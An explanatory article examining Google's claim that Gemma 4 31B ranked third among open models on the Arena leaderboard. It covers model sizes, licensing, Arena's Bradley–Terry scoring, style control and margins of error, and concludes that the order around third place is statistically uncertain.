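# Gemma 4 31B's Third Place among Open Models on the Arena Leaderboard

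## What Google released and what it claimed

Gemma 4 is a family of language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, released on 2 April 2026. Anyone may download the models and run them on their own hardware. On release day, Google announced that the largest, Gemma 4 31B, ranked third among open models on Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The models just above and below it on that list were 13 to 32 times its size. If the rank is a reliable guide to quality, someone with one good graphics card could run a model roughly as good as ones that need many.

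### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. To pick each next token, the model runs the text so far through a long series of calculations. The fixed numbers in those calculations are its parameters, or weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the model can do its tasks. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. "31B" means 31 billion, and Google DeepMind gives the exact count as 30.7 billion in the model card, the fact sheet that comes with the download.

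An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern such models, treats the weights as central to the debate about openness, because whoever has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. Google does not publish the weights of Gemini, its main commercial line, so people can use Gemini only on Google's terms. A model with open weights may still not be open in other respects. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the training data only in outline, as web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025.

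Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Its large open rivals on Arena are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which store many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The Gemma 4 family also includes an MoE model, the 26B-A4B, which has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. It has 25.2 billion parameters in total but only 3.8 billion active ones (hence "A4B"), and Google DeepMind says it runs almost as fast as a model with 4 billion.

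Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token. Google explains in its developer documentation that all 26 billion must still be held in memory, because the next token may need a different eight experts. Roughly, an MoE model's active parameters determine its speed, and its total parameters determine how much memory it needs. Either number can be taken for the model's size, which matters when comparing models by size. In the comments under Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*, for example, a reader asked whether this was simply a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

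Google uses a third way of counting parameters for its two smallest models. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". E2B stores 5.1 billion parameters, but nearly half of them are in tables that give each layer of the model its own small entry for every token. The model looks these entries up and does little arithmetic with them, so Google leaves the tables out of the effective count. Going by the breakdown in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, E2B's effective count of 2.3 billion also omits the separate components that take in images and sound. The developer Simon Willison copied out Google's explanation on release day and added, "I don't entirely understand that" (Willison (2026), in *Gemma 4*).

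In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This helps most in mathematics and coding, but it uses more tokens and so takes longer. Bengio and colleagues call any system that works this way a reasoning system. Gemma 4 uses thinking mode only when its instructions begin with a short marker, so the same download can behave quite differently with and without it. The Arena scores that Google published are labeled "thinking".

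### Four sizes and a new licence

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes in April. The table lists the exact parameter counts from the model card, and the hardware and ranks from Google's announcement.

| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token | Hardware Google aimed at | Arena rank among open models, per Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1B | 2.3B ("effective") | Phones, small boards such as the Raspberry Pi | None given |
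| E4B | 8B | 4.5B ("effective") | Phones, small boards such as the Raspberry Pi | None given |
| 26B-A4B (MoE) | 25.2B | 3.8B | Personal computers, workstations | 6 |
| 31B (dense) | 30.7B | 30.7B | Personal computers, workstations | 3 |

Pages that Google has updated since then list five sizes. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the fifth, a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops, on 3 June. The April claims do not cover this model.

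The two larger models are close in size, but Google built the 26B for speed and the 31B for quality. It expected developers to use the 31B as a base for fine-tuning, which is further training on their own material. Both models take text, images and video as input, and both fit in full precision on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Ars Technica, in the report that Slashdot quoted, put the chip's price at $20,000 and remarked that it was "still local hardware". Owners of ordinary graphics cards need a quantised version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. On release day, Willison tried quantised files of all four models on a laptop. Three worked, but the 31B output an endless row of dashes for every prompt, so Willison had to test it on Google's servers.

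Much of the press coverage focused on the licence. Google had released earlier Gemma models under its own *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to those models and could worry a company's lawyers. Anyone who distributes a copy, or a model built from one, must include Google's list of prohibited uses as an enforceable clause in their own agreement. The terms also cover models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use it believes breaks the rules, and users must delete every copy if Google ends the agreement.

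Gemma 4 came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Google wrote in its Open Source Blog post *Gemma 4* (2026) that it wanted developers to be able to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that a standard licence is easier to assess, for research as well as for business. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called the licence change the most consequential commercial signal in the launch, since the old terms had kept some companies from deploying Gemma.

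The new licence probably had little effect on the ranking. Arena sorts its open models by licence, but the leaderboard extract in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also marks the older Gemma 3 27B as open, despite its restrictive terms. "Third among open models" therefore means third among all the models with downloadable weights that Arena has tested, a group that excludes Gemini, Claude and GPT.

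### Four claims that sound like one

Google wrote in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that on Arena's text leaderboard the 31B was "the #3 open model in the world" and the 26B held "the #6 spot". Google added, "There, Gemma 4 outcompetes models 20x its size." The post's title includes the phrase "Byte for byte, the most capable open models", and Seroter (2026) asserted this outright the same day in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*. The Next Web quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the models "the best open models in the world for their respective sizes".

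Google's four claims concern the model's rank, its size compared with other models, its quality relative to its size, and whether it is the best in its class. Any of them could be true while another is false.

Google's claim that the 31B and 26B models rank third and sixth among open models on the Arena leaderboard is the easiest to check and the least informative. A copy of the leaderboard from the right day, filtered to open models, would settle it. The day matters because scores change as votes come in. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, lists the 31B at 1451 points in a chart and 1452 in a table dated 2 April, and the 26B at 1442 in the chart and 1441 in the table. A one-point difference can be enough to swap two neighbouring models. Ranks also don't show how far apart models are, so the check needs the scores and their margins of error as well as the order. Even then, it would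 only establish which answers Arena's voters preferred, and someone who wants a model for long programming jobs may care about something else.

Google claimed that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size", which means models of 620 billion parameters for the 31B and 520 billion for the 26B. On the natural reading, the claim holds if some open models that large score lower, and it leaves open whether the best ones do. The Next Web reported it as "up to 20 times", which is a fair reading. Qwen3.5 397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is directly below the 31B in Google's chart but is only 13 times as large, so it can't support the claim. Support would have to come from a named model of the claimed size, further down the list, that scores lower by more than the margin of error.

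The "20x" claim also depends on how parameters are counted, and it can only be right by total parameters, the count Google's chart uses. By that count, GLM-5, one of the two open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B, is 24 times its size. But GLM-5 is an MoE model that uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, so by active parameters it is about 1.3 times the size of Gemma 4 31B. The total count is the better guide to how much memory a model needs, and the active count to how much computation it does per token.

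**"Byte for byte, the most capable".** This phrase suggests capability divided by size, as does Google's "intelligence-per-parameter". Arena scores can't be meaningfully divided by size because they have no natural zero, and only the differences between them carry meaning. Dividing anyway gives Gemma 4 31B about 47 points per billion parameters (1452 over 31) and its predecessor Gemma 3 27B about 51 (1365 over 27). This ranks the older model higher although it scores 87 points lower, and it would rank any sufficiently tiny model above both.

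A more sensible test of the claim is whether any open model is better than Gemma 4 without being larger. Google's chart supports Gemma 4 here. The closest rival in size on the chart, Qwen3.5 27B, scores 1404, well below the 31B and also below the slightly smaller 26B. But GLM-5 passes the same test, because no smaller model scores higher, and a model of any size could in principle pass it too. Singling out one family as the most capable for its size would require an agreed figure for how many points a model should gain when its size doubles, and Google gave none. Measuring size in bytes adds another complication, because storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes to about a quarter without changing the parameter count. "Capable" also means more than "preferred by voters", so the claim needs tests of mathematics, coding and tool use as well as votes.

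Hassabis called the four Gemma 4 models "the best open models in the world for their respective sizes". This is the most modest of the claims in one respect, because it does not compare a 31B model with a 744B one. The right evidence is a comparison with open models of nearly the same size on several kinds of task. The claim is also broader than the others because it covers all four models, and Google published no Arena score for two of them, E2B and E4B, so the leaderboard can't be used to check it for those two. Even one test with a close rival casts doubt on the word "best". The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* cited an outside science test on which Qwen3.5 27B scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the 31B, which is practically a tie.

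The 31B's standing in its size class also depends on who defines the classes. In its July technical report, Google made the narrower claim that the 31B was "the leading dense open model" on Arena as of 19 June. "Dense" describes a model's design rather than its size, and every open model above the 31B in the accompanying table is a mixture of experts.

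## How to read an Arena score and rank

Arena uses a statistical model to turn its visitors' blind votes into scores, then sorts the scores to get ranks such as Gemma 4 31B's third place. The gap between two scores can be converted into how often voters would prefer one model to the other.

### How a vote becomes data

Arena collects the votes in what it calls Battle Mode. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes how visitors can pick one of the two answers, vote "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can choose a winner. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals the models' names after the vote and draws new models for the next prompt. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The leaderboard also excludes votes from Arena's Side by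 Side mode, where visitors choose which two models to compare.

Visitors write the prompts, so the test has no fixed set of questions and no answer key. In the roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, the average prompt was 95 tokens long and the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most visitors asked one question and voted on the replies. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

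Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the main filters, two of which Arena tightened in July 2025. One removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking "What is your name?" A language model flags these conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. The other limits how many votes Arena keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes and stops a popular riddle from having a large effect on the ranking.

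In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people whose votes look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had sketched such a test in their paper. Their test compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models, and flags the visitor if the votes taken together are too improbable.

### From votes to scores

Arena fits the remaining votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

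P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B on the right-hand side are the two models' scores. With Google's figures for 2 April, 1452 for Gemma 4 31B and 1365 for Gemma 3 27B, B − A is −87, and 10^(−87/400) is about 0.61, so the chance is 1/1.61, or 0.62. The formula predicts that the newer model would win about 62 battles in 100. That is a clear advantage, but voters would still prefer the older model 38 times in 100. The 11-point gap between the 31B and the 26B comes to only about 52 wins in 100.

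| Gap in points | Expected wins in 100 for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 87 | 62 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

Strictly, these figures are wins plus half the ties, because Arena chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss when it adopted the model in 2023.

Arena's software finds the scores by adjusting them all together until they make the actual votes as likely as possible, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. A model that wins half its battles against strong opponents therefore scores higher than one that wins half against weak opponents, and Arena can compare two models that have never battled each other. The 62 in 100 is a prediction based on battles against many other models, not a count of 100 battles between the two Gemmas. The true figure could differ, because a single score can't show that a model is good at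 code and poor at poetry. Chiang and colleagues allow for this by calculating the margins of error with a method that, in large samples, works even if real win rates don't follow the formula exactly.

New models have fewer votes than old ones, and Arena stops collecting votes for models it has retired. Since July 2025, Arena has therefore weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often similar battles appear. This keeps heavily sampled models from dominating the fit but widens the margins of error.

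The formula uses only B − A, so adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) explains that Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings, which it calls "purely cosmetic". The base of the exponent does matter when converting points into wins. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) includes code copied from Arena's notebook that sets the base at 10. With base e (about 2.718), which statisticians use more often, 87 points would mean only 55 wins in 100.

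A score from one fit can't be compared with a score from another. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that Arena released under its former name, LMArena, includes a worked example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124, 241 points below Gemma 3 27B's 1365. Yet on the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th and Gemma 3 27B is 211th. The worked example used a different set of votes and a different zero point, so its 1124 can only be compared with other scores in that example.

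Google's chart labels the scores "Elo", after the chess rating system. The name is loose but understandable, because Arena's current method, Bradley–Terry, uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning. An Elo system updates two players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight, because people get better or worse at chess. Arena used Elo when it launched in 2023, but the ratings fluctuated too much. It switched to Bradley–Terry later that year, reasoning that it had a record of every battle and that most models don't change, so the order of the votes no longer affects the scores. The assumption that a model stays the same is safest for open-weight models like Gemma, since the owner of a hosted model can change it without notice.

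### Style control

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a model could gain votes by adding headings and bold type. Arena corrects for this with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. It adds a term to the formula for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A − S)/400))

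S is the number of points that A's style is worth in that battle. In the original version, it depends on the length of each answer in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The software estimates how much each of these is worth at the same time as the models' scores. If voters often choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the software attributes those wins to length.

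Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens is therefore about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20 divided by 1,020), but about 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20 divided by 60). Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This matters for the 31B because the correction is meant to keep small models from ranking higher just by writing attractively.

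The correction is imperfect because it relies on existing votes rather than an experiment that changed only style. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which may be both longer and better. Style control could then remove some of the credit for a good explanation as well as the credit for padding. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

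### Ranks, rank ranges and the list of open models

Arena prints each score with a confidence interval, a plus-or-minus figure that gives the range in which the score could plausibly lie given the number of votes. The example in *Arena-Rank* uses 95% intervals. More votes narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. On a small board from December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a model with 202 votes had an interval of ±45 points and one with 1,625 votes had ±18. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

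The published rank ignores these intervals. Arena sorts the models by score and gives every one its own place, so a model can be third by a fraction of a point. Next to the rank it prints a range, the rank spread, which does use the intervals:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

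Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

The range of possible ranks can be very wide. Arena also publishes the text board without style control, and on a copy from the second half of 2026, the higher of Google's two Apache 2.0 models, which is almost certainly the 31B, is 64th overall with 1442 ± 8 points from 5,894 votes. The intervals of 39 models lie entirely above its own, so its best possible rank is 40th. Another 47 overlap with it, so its worst possible rank is 87th. Even a very precise score would leave the rank uncertain, because so many models in this part of the table have nearly the same score. One of Google's closed models on the same board also has 1442 points, with 85,799 votes and an interval of only ±3, but its possible ranks still run from 46th to 80th.

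Arena used to publish only a model's best possible rank, using a formula given in the paper by Chiang and colleagues. Under that rule, several models could share a place, and the 31B would have been 40th on this board. An older rank and a newer one may therefore differ even if no votes have changed.

The leaderboard shows each model's licence, and the open-model ranking is the same list with proprietary models hidden and the rest renumbered from 1. On the board without style control, 63 models rank above the 31B. Of these, 50 are proprietary and 13 have downloadable weights, so the 31B is 64th overall and 14th among open models. Neither rank determines the other. If five new closed models had entered at the top, the 31B would have fallen to 69th overall but stayed 14th among open models. Similarly, its third place among open models in April doesn't show how many closed models scored higher.

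Filtering the leaderboard to open models doesn't remove the uncertainty in rank. Applying Arena's rule to those models alone gives Gemma 4 31B a range from 8th to 24th.

### What changed on 12 May 2026

In March, Arena began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May, six weeks after the Gemma 4 release, it started including votes from these battles in its leaderboards, and over the following month it gradually added the earlier ones.

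The new votes come from conversations already under way, so the models have earlier turns to take into account. The prompts also tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena drops the battle if the visitor skips the vote, so each of these votes is for one answer rather than a tie.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat, perhaps because the style carried over. This second bias could affect Gemma, since someone who had been talking to Gemini might be more likely to favour an answer from another Google model.

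Arena corrected both biases on its text, vision, search and document boards the same way it corrects for style. One new term in the formula accounts for the advantage of the left-hand position in these battles, and another for the advantage of a shared organisation. Fitting the formula estimates the size of each advantage, so a model should not gain points from where its answer appeared or from whose chat it joined. How well this works depends on whether one average correction suits every model, which is unclear from Arena's description.

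The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals and make the ranks more stable. Arena also warned that scores might shift slightly for models active between March and May, including Gemma 4, which joined the text leaderboard on 2 April. Google's April figures include none of these votes, so a small difference between the 31B's April and June scores need not mean that voters changed their minds about it.

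### Common reading errors

A gap of a few points can span many ranks or only one, depending on how crowded that part of the table is. On the board without style control, the models in 64th and 80th place are eight points apart, which the formula converts to about 51 wins in 100. The models in 315th and 316th place, near the bottom, are nine points apart. Someone choosing between two models can learn more from their scores than from their ranks, by subtracting one score from the other, converting the gap into wins and checking whether the intervals overlap.

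Arena calculates scores separately for each board. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had 1520 points on the overall text board and 1537 on the board for mathematics prompts (Arena, 2026). This doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics than at other things, because the two boards use different votes and there is no fixed conversion between their points. Its position relative to other models on each board would be better evidence.

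Scores and ranks from different dates are hard to compare because new votes come in, new models join and Arena may change its method. On 22 November the 31B was 84th of 427 models on the default text board, 20 places lower than on the copy without style control. Some of that difference may be due to style control and some to newer models, but the two ranks alone don't show how much each contributed. Score gaps between models on the same board are safer to compare. On the board without style control, the 31B's score is 10 points lower than the one Google published in April, but Google's best model under the old Gemma licence, evidently Gemma 3 27B, has also dropped, to 1358. The gap between them is now 84 points instead of 87, and either gap implies that the 31B would win about 62 times in 100.

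A high score on Arena's text board is only indirect evidence that a model is good at mathematics, programming or long agentic tasks. Arena describes the board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" and has separate boards for work such as building websites, reading documents and using tools. A voter on the text board may not notice a wrong date or a bug in the code, and usually has no reason to check whether the model could work on a long task for an hour.

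## Working out which open models it trailed and which it beat

Google supported its claim of third place with a chart of Arena scores as of 1 April 2026, the day before the release. The chart plots ten open models by score and total size, and the image description on Google's product page gives the scores. Sorting these models by score and adding their makers and licences gives most of the open-model table at release. The chart omits the fifth-place model, so that row depends on other evidence.

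| Place among open models | Model | Maker | Score | Total parameters | Size compared with the 31B | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 1456 | 744B | 24 times | MIT |
| 2 | Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1455 | 1,000B | 32 times | Modified MIT |
| 3 | Gemma 4 31B | Google | 1451 | 31B | Same | Apache 2.0 |
| 4 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 1450 | 397B | 13 times | Apache 2.0 |
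| 5 | Probably GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 1442 to 1450 | 355B | 11 times | MIT |
| 6 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | 1442 | 25B | 0.8 times | Apache 2.0 |
| Lower | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Thinking | DeepSeek | 1425 | 671B | 22 times | MIT |
| Lower | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Alibaba | 1416 | 122B | 4 times | Apache 2.0 |
| Lower | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 1416 | 675B | 22 times | Apache 2.0 |
| Lower | Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 1404 | 27B | 0.9 times | Apache 2.0 |
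| Lower | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 1354 | About 120B | 4 times | Apache 2.0 |

The sizes of the largest Chinese models come from Raschka (2026), *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the DeepSeek row, "Exp" marks an experimental version that Arena listed in October 2025. Arena added the finished V3.2 in December, but Google's chart doesn't show it. Google's figures for 2 April differ slightly but don't change the order of the rows.

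MIT, like Apache 2.0, is a standard licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot's modified version mainly adds that very large products must display the model's name.

Chinese companies held four of the top six places and Google held the other two. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Arena called the 31B the highest-ranked American open model. The only American model on the chart from another company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is almost four times as large and scores 97 points lower. By Arena's formula, the 31B would win about 64% of battles against it.

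### The missing model in fifth place

The 26B is fifth from the top of Google's chart, but Google's post ranked it sixth. This is unlikely to be a mistake, because Latent Space also reported sixth place, from Arena's launch announcement. Some other open model must have scored between the 26B's 1442 and Qwen3.5-397B's 1450.

The best clue is from the bank MUFG, whose *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) lists the top 40 models on Arena's leaderboard as of 8 April, open and closed together. GLM-5 is 23rd, Kimi K2.5 Thinking 25th, Gemma 4 31B 29th, Qwen3.5-397B 33rd and GLM-4.7 39th. Gemma 4 26B is not in the top 40.

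MUFG's list dates from six days after the release, but the order seems to have changed little in that time. Latent Space reported that the 31B started in 27th place overall, two places higher than on MUFG's list. Arena added Dola Seed 2.0 Pro on 6 April and GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and both rank above the 31B on the list, which accounts for the drop. GLM-5.1 is also an open model, but it arrived too late to count in the ranking at release.

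Without GLM-5.1, GLM-4.7 is the fifth open model on the list. Arena had ranked it since 31 December. It was Z.ai's main model before GLM-5, and Raschka describes it as one of the strongest open-weight models of its time.

However, MUFG's list has two other Chinese models, MiMo V2 Pro and LongCat Flash Chat Exp, between Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7. If Arena had counted either as open and GLM-4.7 was already ahead of the 26B, the 26B would have been seventh or lower. Alternatively, one of the two could have been fifth at release, and GLM-4.7 could have overtaken the 26B during the following six days. The scores were close enough for this to be possible, but it requires an extra coincidence.

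If GLM-4.7 was fifth, all five places above the 26B were taken, so three large open models that Google left off its chart must have ranked below both Gemmas. Arena had added these models, Step 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M2.5 and Trinity Large, to its text board in February. Raschka gives their sizes as 196, 230 and 400 billion parameters, or about 6, 7 and 13 times the size of the 31B.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and joined the board on 11 March, did even worse. Arena's monthly roundup, *March 2026* (2026), places it only in the top 50 open models for text. So the chart was selective, but most of the models it left out help Google's case.

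### Testing "20x its size"

Four models on Google's chart are large enough to test the claim that the 31B beats models 20 times its size. The 31B trails two of them and beats the other two. The table below also includes the two models that ranked just below the 31B, which are somewhat smaller than these four.

| Model | Size compared with the 31B | The 31B's lead in points | The 31B's expected wins in 100 |
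|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 32 times | −4 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5 | 24 times | −5 | 49.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 times | 35 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Thinking | 22 times | 26 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 13 times | 1 | 50.1 |
| GLM-4.7 (probable fifth place) | 11 times | 1 to 9 | 50.1 to 51.3 |

The claim is therefore true of Mistral Large 3, which the 31B led by 35 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which it led by 26. Both leads are too large to be due to chance variation in the votes. The 31B's score had a margin of error of about ±9 at release. Even if DeepSeek's margin had been as wide as ±10, the margin on the difference would have been about ±13, half the lead.

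Qwen3.5-397B is too small to count toward Google's claim, and a one-point lead over it would be weak evidence anyway. Google's wording is consistent with two models ranking ahead of the 31B, but it would be wrong to conclude that Gemma 4 beats the largest open models in general.

Google's claim about beating much larger models fits the 26B better than the 31B. The 26B leads DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 17 points and Mistral Large 3 by 26, which the rating formula converts to about 52 and 54 wins in 100. Both models have about 27 times as many total parameters as the 26B, so Google could have accurately written "more than 25 times."

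On Google's chart, the 31B beats the very large models of the previous autumn and narrowly trails those of the winter. Arena listed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in October 2025 and Mistral Large 3 at the start of December, so both had been out for at least four months when Gemma 4 arrived. Arena added Kimi K2.5 Thinking on 27 January and GLM-5 on 11 February. The result is still notable for a model that fits on one data-centre chip, but some of it may reflect half a year of progress across the field.

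Extra size also seems to have added fairly few points on this board, at least within one company's range. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models score 1404 at 27 billion parameters, 1416 at 122 billion and 1450 at 397 billion. The largest has nearly fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest and would win about 57 of every 100 battles against it.

The difference between Z.ai's models is even smaller. Raschka thinks GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7's benchmark results largely because it has twice as many parameters. If GLM-4.7 was fifth, GLM-5 led it on Arena by between 6 and 14 points, which amounts to at most 52 wins in 100. When doubling the size adds so little, a good small model can overtake a mediocre large one without being far ahead of other models its own size. The "20x" figure is large partly because the gaps between scores are small.

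### What a few points are worth

GLM-5, in first place, led the third-place 31B by five points. Under Arena's formula, GLM-5's expected win rate against the 31B is 1/(1 + 10^(−5/400)), or about 50.7%. Kimi K2.5 Thinking led the 31B by four points, which gives it an expected win rate of 50.6%. The 31B led Qwen3.5-397B by one point, which gives the 31B an expected win rate of 50.1%.

The five-point gap between the 31B and GLM-5 reflects a preference so weak that someone who used them side by side for a year could hardly notice it. If voters compared only these two models, with no ties, Arena would need about 18,500 votes to shrink the 95% margin of error to five points. For the one-point gap between the 31B and Qwen3.5-397B, it would need about 460,000 votes to shrink the margin to one point.

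The chart makes such differences look larger than they are, because its vertical axis runs only from 1350 to 1460. A model at the top of that 110-point range would beat one at the bottom only about 65 times in 100. The chart supports the claim that the 31B performs about as well as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking on Arena, but gives much weaker support to any particular order among the three.

### Separating first place from fourth

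Google gave no margins of error with its April scores, although they existed. By March, visitors to Arena's leaderboard could already display each model's total votes and range of possible ranks. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, with the publication date of every entry, so anyone can look up the rankings for a particular day.

In the blog post *Gemma 4 Is Here*, dodistyo copied some of the scores and their margins of error at the time: 1452 ± 9 for the 31B, 1449 ± 6 for Qwen3.5-397B and 1441 ± 9 for the 26B. The two Gemma scores match Google's for 2 April, so these margins should be close to those behind the chart.

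The blog doesn't give margins for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking. The nearest published margins, ±5 and ±4 as of 19 June, are in the leaderboard extract in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. These are probably a little too narrow for April, because Arena began counting many more votes in May, and the margin for Qwen3.5-397B fell from ±6 to ±4 over the same period. Using the June margins for the two leaders therefore makes the differences between the models look slightly more certain than they were.

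| Model | Score on 1 April | Margin | Interval | Date of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1456 | ±5 | 1451 to 1461 | June |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 | ±4 | 1451 to 1459 | June |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | ±9 | 1442 to 1460 | Release |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1450 | ±6 | 1444 to 1456 | Release |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1442 | ±9 | 1433 to 1451 | Release |

The intervals of the top four all overlap, and the 31B's interval contains the scores of the other three. But two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so a better test is to calculate the margin of error on the gap between them. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, that margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

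The margin of error on the difference between GLM-5 and the 31B is √(5² + 9²), or about 10 points. GLM-5's five-point lead could therefore range from a 15-point lead to a 5-point deficit. Kimi K2.5 Thinking's lead over the 31B is 4 ± 10 points, and the 31B's lead over Qwen3.5-397B is 1 ± 11. Zero is well inside all three ranges, so the votes don't show which model in each pair is better.

None of the six possible pairs among the top four shows a statistically significant difference at the usual 95% level. In the three pairs without Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5 leads Kimi K2.5 Thinking by 1 ± 6 points, Kimi K2.5 Thinking leads Qwen3.5-397B by 5 ± 7, and first-place GLM-5 leads fourth-place Qwen3.5-397B by only 6 ± 8.

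The order still contains a little information. Taking the scores and margins at face value, there is roughly an 83% chance that GLM-5 was really ahead of the 31B, and a 79% chance that Kimi K2.5 Thinking was. The chance that the 31B was really ahead of Qwen3.5-397B is only 57%. The chance that it was ahead of the smaller Gemma 4 26B is 92%, which is still below the usual standard.

Arena calculates all the scores together, so their errors aren't fully independent and these percentages are approximate. Even with a moderate correction, the order around third place would remain uncertain, because every gap there is at most half its margin of error.

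The 31B leads Qwen3.5-122B by 35 ± 11 points (dodistyo gives the Qwen model's own margin as ±6). The data at release were precise enough to distinguish the 31B from models well below it, but not from its neighbours.

### How few votes it takes to change the order

The 31B's margin of ±9 suggests that its score was based on roughly 4,700 votes. On the later board without style control, 5,894 votes gave the model a margin of ±8, and the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of votes.

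Near an even match, one point of score is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, or about seven votes out of 4,700. If seven voters had switched from the 31B to the other answer, its one-point lead over Qwen3.5-397B would have disappeared. Turning about 27 losses into wins would have brought it level with Kimi K2.5 Thinking, and turning about 34 would have brought it level with GLM-5. Each of these changes involves less than 1% of the votes.

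Even fewer changed votes might be enough if they were in battles against the rival model, since each would lower one model's score and raise the other's.

Huang, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same fragility at the top of Arena's board. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would swap two models. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to confirm the swap. In a public set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with prepared questions and expert judges, they had to remove about 3% of the votes to change the top model.

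This is a worst case, because the researchers chose which two votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The leader changed mostly because the top two models were nearly tied, and by the estimate above, the 31B and Qwen3.5-397B were nearly tied too.

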